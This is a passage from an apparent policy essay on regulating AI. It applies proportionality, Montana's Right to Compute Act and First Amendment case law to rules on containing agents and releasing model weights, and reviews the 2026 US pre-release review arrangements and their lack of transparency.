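The White House Accord gives the companies that signed it little assurance that the others will keep their word, because it isn't binding. Baker Botts observes that its controls also don't appear to apply to the wider AI industry, so signatories have no promise from smaller firms. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is expected to compel testimony and documents. The investigation may reveal whether those companies have been honest about their precautions,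 but it won't tell a small firm which precautions to take.

Some operators have their own hardware and do not fear the police, so no national rule will stop them. A hospital has to rely on its own defences against their agents. A government that requires researchers to contain their agents therefore has good reason to pay for repairs to hospital computers as well.

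## Liberty, speech and concentrated power as limits on the rules

Limiting which computers an agent can reach costs a careful researcher time and some freedom, even if he would never have caused an accident. Courts in Germany, Canada, Britain and elsewhere use a test called proportionality to decide whether a law takes too much freedom from people like him. It has four steps:

- legitimate aim: the law pursues a purpose important enough to justify limiting a right
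- suitability: the law helps to achieve that purpose
- necessity: no milder measure would achieve it about as well
- fair balance: the benefits outweigh the burden on the people whom the law restricts

A law has to pass all four tests. Legitimate aim and necessity resemble premises 1 and 4 of the main argument. Suitability and fair balance add the two requirements missing from those premises.

| Step | Ban on running powerful models privately | Identity check by a provider | Limit on what a connected agent can reach |
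|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Yes: fewer attacks and accidents | Yes: deterring and tracing misuse | Yes: fewer break-ins |
| Suitability | Weak: criminals can hide a machine at home | Partial: criminals can forge papers or download a model | Good for accidents, weak against criminals |
| Necessity | Fails: rules on storage and connection are milder | Passes where logs alone can't identify the user | Passes: reports and insurance come after the damage |
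| Fair balance | Fails for most users | Depends on what people need the check for | Passes if the law exempts work that needs wider access |

A defender of the ban could reply that it would prevent a few accidents that milder rules would not. Suppose private users would cause 100 accidents a year, and that a limit on connections would prevent 90 and a ban 95. A very strict reading of the necessity step would then allow the ban, because the limit prevents fewer accidents. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), Lord Reed, a judge of Britain's Supreme Court, asked instead whether a milder measure would compromise the aim unacceptably, and a legislature may decide that five more accidents are acceptable. Even if it decides otherwise, the ban's supporters have to show that preventing those five accidents is worth the extra loss of freedom, since the limit would have prevented the other 90 anyway.

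The identity check is easy to defend for someone who wants a model with fewer safeguards against hacking, but much harder for someone who wants to ask an ordinary chatbot about an illness or a corrupt minister, because anonymity matters more to that person and the danger to others is small. Similarly, a limit on connections is reasonable for an agent that can break into computers but excessive for one that struggles to fill in a form.

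### A right to compute

Montana has written a stricter test into law. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources privately for lawful purposes. The state may restrict this only if doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A narrowly tailored rule covers little beyond the conduct that causes the problem. American courts apply much the same test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental rights. Legislators in Ohio have proposed similar protections, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding them to the state constitution.

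A Montana law against running a model on an offline machine (case A) would almost certainly fail this test, but a containment rule for powerful agents (case B) would have a much better chance. The Act itself requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the government. That is reasonable for rules on private use, but it could be a problem for publication (case D), because the government may not have proof until after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

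The Act also protects people less firmly than its wording suggests. A later legislature can repeal it or pass a conflicting law, and the Act can't override federal law. It protects only lawful purposes, so a court would have to decide what happens when a new statute makes a purpose unlawful. It has no separate fair-balance step, although a judge could consider the burden on users when deciding whether the government's interest is compelling.

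### From encryption to model weights

Opponents of AI rules in the United States can also appeal to the First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging freedom of speech. The argument that code is speech comes from a dispute in the 1990s, when federal export rules treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued, arguing that the requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before anyone has heard it. In 1996, a federal court agreed, holding that source code (the text that programmers write and read) is speech. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules, and the appeals court never ruled again, so *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts.

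Two later appeals decisions are more useful for predicting how judges would treat AI. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when assessing the government's reasons for regulating it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a website that posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function and not the ideas it expressed. A rule against publishing a model's weights might survive for the same reason if it were based on the model's ability to attack computers.

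In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights. Engineers read and discuss training code much as they would a textbook, but nobody communicates by going through trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine executes, and write that the appeals court in *Bernstein* declined to protect it. But in its opinion, since withdrawn, the court expressed no view on object code because the case didn't raise the issue, so their comparison has less legal support than they suggest. An opponent could add that scientists study published weights to learn how models work, which makes publishing them look more like sharing research.

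Whether a model's output is protected speech is a separate question. In one of the first cases, a judge wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) objects that if outputs aren't speech, the government could dictate what models may and must produce. Salib (2024) argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* that nobody communicates through an output that no human chose. Mark and Scher think courts will protect text that a person uses a model to write, as an amplified form of that person's speech, but won't treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own.

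This dispute has little bearing on case B, since breaking into a hospital's network isn't speech under any of these theories. It would matter a great deal if officials made permission to release a model depend on its output about politics.

### When the law may require approval

*Governing AI R&D* mainly concludes that courts would probably allow a law requiring government approval before a company releases a model. Mark and Scher treat this requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which judges tolerate if the procedure is fair. They expect courts to be much less receptive to a law that lets officials classify AI research as secret, because it would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

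American courts developed the requirements for a fair procedure in cases about film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proving that the law doesn't protect it. Proposals to make AI developers prove that their models are safe would reverse that burden. Such a law would be vulnerable if model weights are speech; otherwise, Congress has more freedom to write one.

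Mark and Scher see administrative law as a bigger obstacle than free speech. Under the major questions doctrine, which covers issues of major economic and political importance, an agency can't create an approval scheme unless Congress has clearly given it the power. Even with that power, the usual procedure for making regulations could take so long that new models would make the regulations outdated.

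The paper shouldn't reassure legislators too much, because Scher works at MIRI, which supports restrictions on dangerous AI, and Mark and Scher say on their web page for the paper that the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise and call the analysis a starting point. The revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, still concludes that free-speech protection "does not foreclose regulation". It adds that the government must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because that determines when officials owe the developer a fair hearing.

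### Power over people without access

An approval scheme can satisfy the courts and still leave too much power in a few hands. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this argument against the licensing proposal of Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He starts by claiming that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee has to deny people access to the weights and offer them only a restricted service.

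The companies that host the service still have the full model. Their staff can study it, modify it, use it without the safeguards and build the next model faster with it, which increases the companies' lead. Howard expects people who want power to steal the weights or get jobs at these companies or the government departments that supervise them. He thinks a licensing board with the final say on who may build the best models could become the most powerful group in the world.

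Most people who would lose power in this way are third parties, like the hospital's patients. They don't run frontier models and never agreed that someone else should have better models than they do. If a company used its unrestricted model to break into a rival's systems, or an official used one to track down critics, the restrictions would have made the harm easier to inflict. A legislature that counts a small chance of an attack on a hospital should therefore also count the chance that someone with privileged access abuses it.

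Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly designate the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election. This would seriously harm voters, but California's definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't cover it because no computer would break down and no patient would die.

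But rules aren't the only cause of concentrated power. Howard mentions that Google has more data than its competitors and makes its own chips. He also argues that restrictions are futile because any large firm could train a model for about $100 million. If so, many organisations could catch up, and his worry is mostly about ordinary people, who can't afford to train a model and wouldn't steal one.

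So far, access to good models has been less concentrated than he feared. By July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with the leading American models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. That reduces the power of American companies, but it also makes American restrictions less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from attackers.

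One reply to Howard is to give different users different levels of access, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. This leaves a smaller gap between insiders and everyone else than a simple ban would, but insiders could still abuse the full version, and they would decide who else gets it.

Public oversight, such as outside audits of accepted and refused applications, addresses those decisions, but auditors who look only at customers will miss what the company does with its own model. The law would also have to limit the licensed companies. For example, it could require them to have two people approve each use of a model without safeguards and to keep a record that an auditor can read, and it could forbid them to use the model against competitors or for political campaigns. Officials with access need similar limits, which only courts and the legislature can enforce reliably.

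Howard proposes milder alternatives. He would regulate harmful uses, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks before some connections. He reasons that a model only calculates numbers until someone connects it to a system that can act. This closely matches the difference between cases A and B, so one of the sharpest critics of licensing accepts a kind of containment rule. His reasoning is less convincing for case D, because publishing the weights lets people connect the model without telling anyone.

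### When a rule disarms the defender

A restriction can also stop people from protecting themselves. The American philosopher Michael Huemer makes this argument about guns in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003). He imagines a killer who breaks into a house where the intended victim keeps a gun by the bed. As the victim reaches for it, someone else in the house grabs the gun and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer thinks taking the gun is about as wrong as holding the victim down would have been.

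He argues that a state which bans guns similarly violates the rights of people who would have used one to save their lives. If so, a ban that saved slightly more lives than were lost because of it would still be wrong, because the state would be violating those rights to protect others. To be justified, the ban would have to save many more lives than were lost.

The closest case in AI is that of Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese open-weight model against its attackers because of the restrictions on closed ones. If the law had forbidden it to run that model, the state would have been roughly like the person who took the gun. The American providers were more like a neighbour who won't lend his gun. Hugging Face has a weaker complaint against them, since refusing to help someone is usually less serious than taking away their means of defence.

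AI differs from guns in ways that weaken the objection. Someone facing a killer at night can't wait for help, but a hospital can arrange in advance for a security firm or an AI provider to assist it. A small group of defenders can also protect many others by finding a flaw and distributing the fix, whereas a gun mostly protects people near its owner.

Suppose that keeping a model's weights private for six months prevents 20 attacks on hospitals, but four other hospitals each suffer an attack they would otherwise have stopped. Someone who counts every victim equally would support the restriction because it prevents 16 attacks overall. Huemer might not, since it prevents only five attacks for each one it allows. If the law gives those four hospitals access to the model through a provider, the two sides no longer need to agree on how many attacks a restriction must prevent for each one it allows.

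A restriction on defensive tools should therefore include an exemption that works quickly enough to be useful. Hospitals and other likely targets could register in advance, so that a provider can give them access within minutes of an attack. Companies not previously seen as targets would need an emergency procedure, with later checks on how they used the model.

### American officials and the release of new models

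In 2026, the US government began influencing who could use new AI models, although it had no licensing law. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, disclaimed any licensing requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the order's pre-release review mandatory. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public for 19 days.

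Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news", since OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

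CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two unnamed people, that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. One of the two said that future releases would require explicit government approval of the partners. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to ChinaTechNews.

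Both accounts could be partly true. A company can make the final decision and still do whatever officials ask, especially if it has just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks. OpenAI's public statement is stronger evidence of government influence than anything the anonymous sources said, because the company had no obvious reason to invent the request.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had shown it to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 groups from left and right had asked for its publication. It was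 still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal website Lawfare, described the arrangement as a new "de facto" licensing system. By early December, the press had not reported that it had been published.

Adam Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, so the two descriptions aren't independent. But people with other politics share the concern. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing early users could allow "weaponization" against companies it is in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The head of the Federal Trade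 Commission, whom the president appointed, has warned more generally that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts.

A security review of new models has a legitimate aim. In April, an early version of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and De Mooy, who criticises the review's secrecy, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle. But outsiders cannot judge whether the review is suitable, necessary or fairly balanced without knowing which models it covers and what officials do with the results.

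Legal authority is also doubtful. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the administration couldn't lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Export control law is such a statute, so the order against Anthropic may have been lawful, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have issued one too. But a power to control exports is a poor basis for choosing which American companies get a model first. And if a developer simply does what officials ask, the government never issues an order that a court could review, which leaves a competitor or customer who loses out with very little to challenge.

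### What officials owe the people they restrict

De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, with published thresholds and deadlines, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. Even a strict rule can be fair if people can find out what it requires and get mistakes in applying it corrected. Officials therefore have a duty to publish their criteria, give reasons to the people they restrict, allow them to appeal and review the restrictions periodically.

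Published criteria come first because developers need to read a rule to follow it. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the benchmarks under the executive order are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

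Officials can publish a rule while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy explains that export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly announce that a review applies to any AI model that completes a certain share of multi-stage attacks on a test network, without publishing the attacks.

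When officials give reasons for their decisions, a refused developer can see what to fix, and a judge can compare the reasons with the criteria. Giving reasons also makes it harder for officials to treat two political parties or two hospitals differently without anyone noticing. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals of June 2026 an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. If a full explanation would reveal a dangerous flaw, officials can publish a summary and show the rest to a judge.

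Applicants need a right to appeal because even a good test will lead to some wrongful refusals. Someone who didn't make the original decision must hear the appeal, and must do so quickly, since a new model may be outdated by the time an ordinary lawsuit ends. If officials miss their deadline, the law could let a provider release a hosted model, because the provider can still shut it down later. Publishing weights can't be undone, so in that case the law could let officials ask a court for more time.

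In an emergency, officials may have to stop a model's release first and explain afterwards, for example if tests suggest that it could shut down hospitals tomorrow. The Center for American Progress would let Congress give the president temporary power to do this, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An emergency order should also expire after a fixed period unless the government proves to a court that the danger remains.

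Periodic review matters because the reason for a restriction can disappear. If open-weight models catch up with a restricted model after four months and officials review the restriction once a year, the restriction could outlast its usefulness by eight months. A review can also lead to a tighter rule, for example if a newer model can get around precautions that worked on earlier ones. Reviewers need figures on applications, refusals, waiting times and incidents. Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

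The more a rule takes away, the more elaborate these protections must be. A registration form that takes an afternoon may need only clear instructions and a way to correct errors. A rule that can stop a hospital's security team from using a model during an attack needs someone who can hear an appeal that night.
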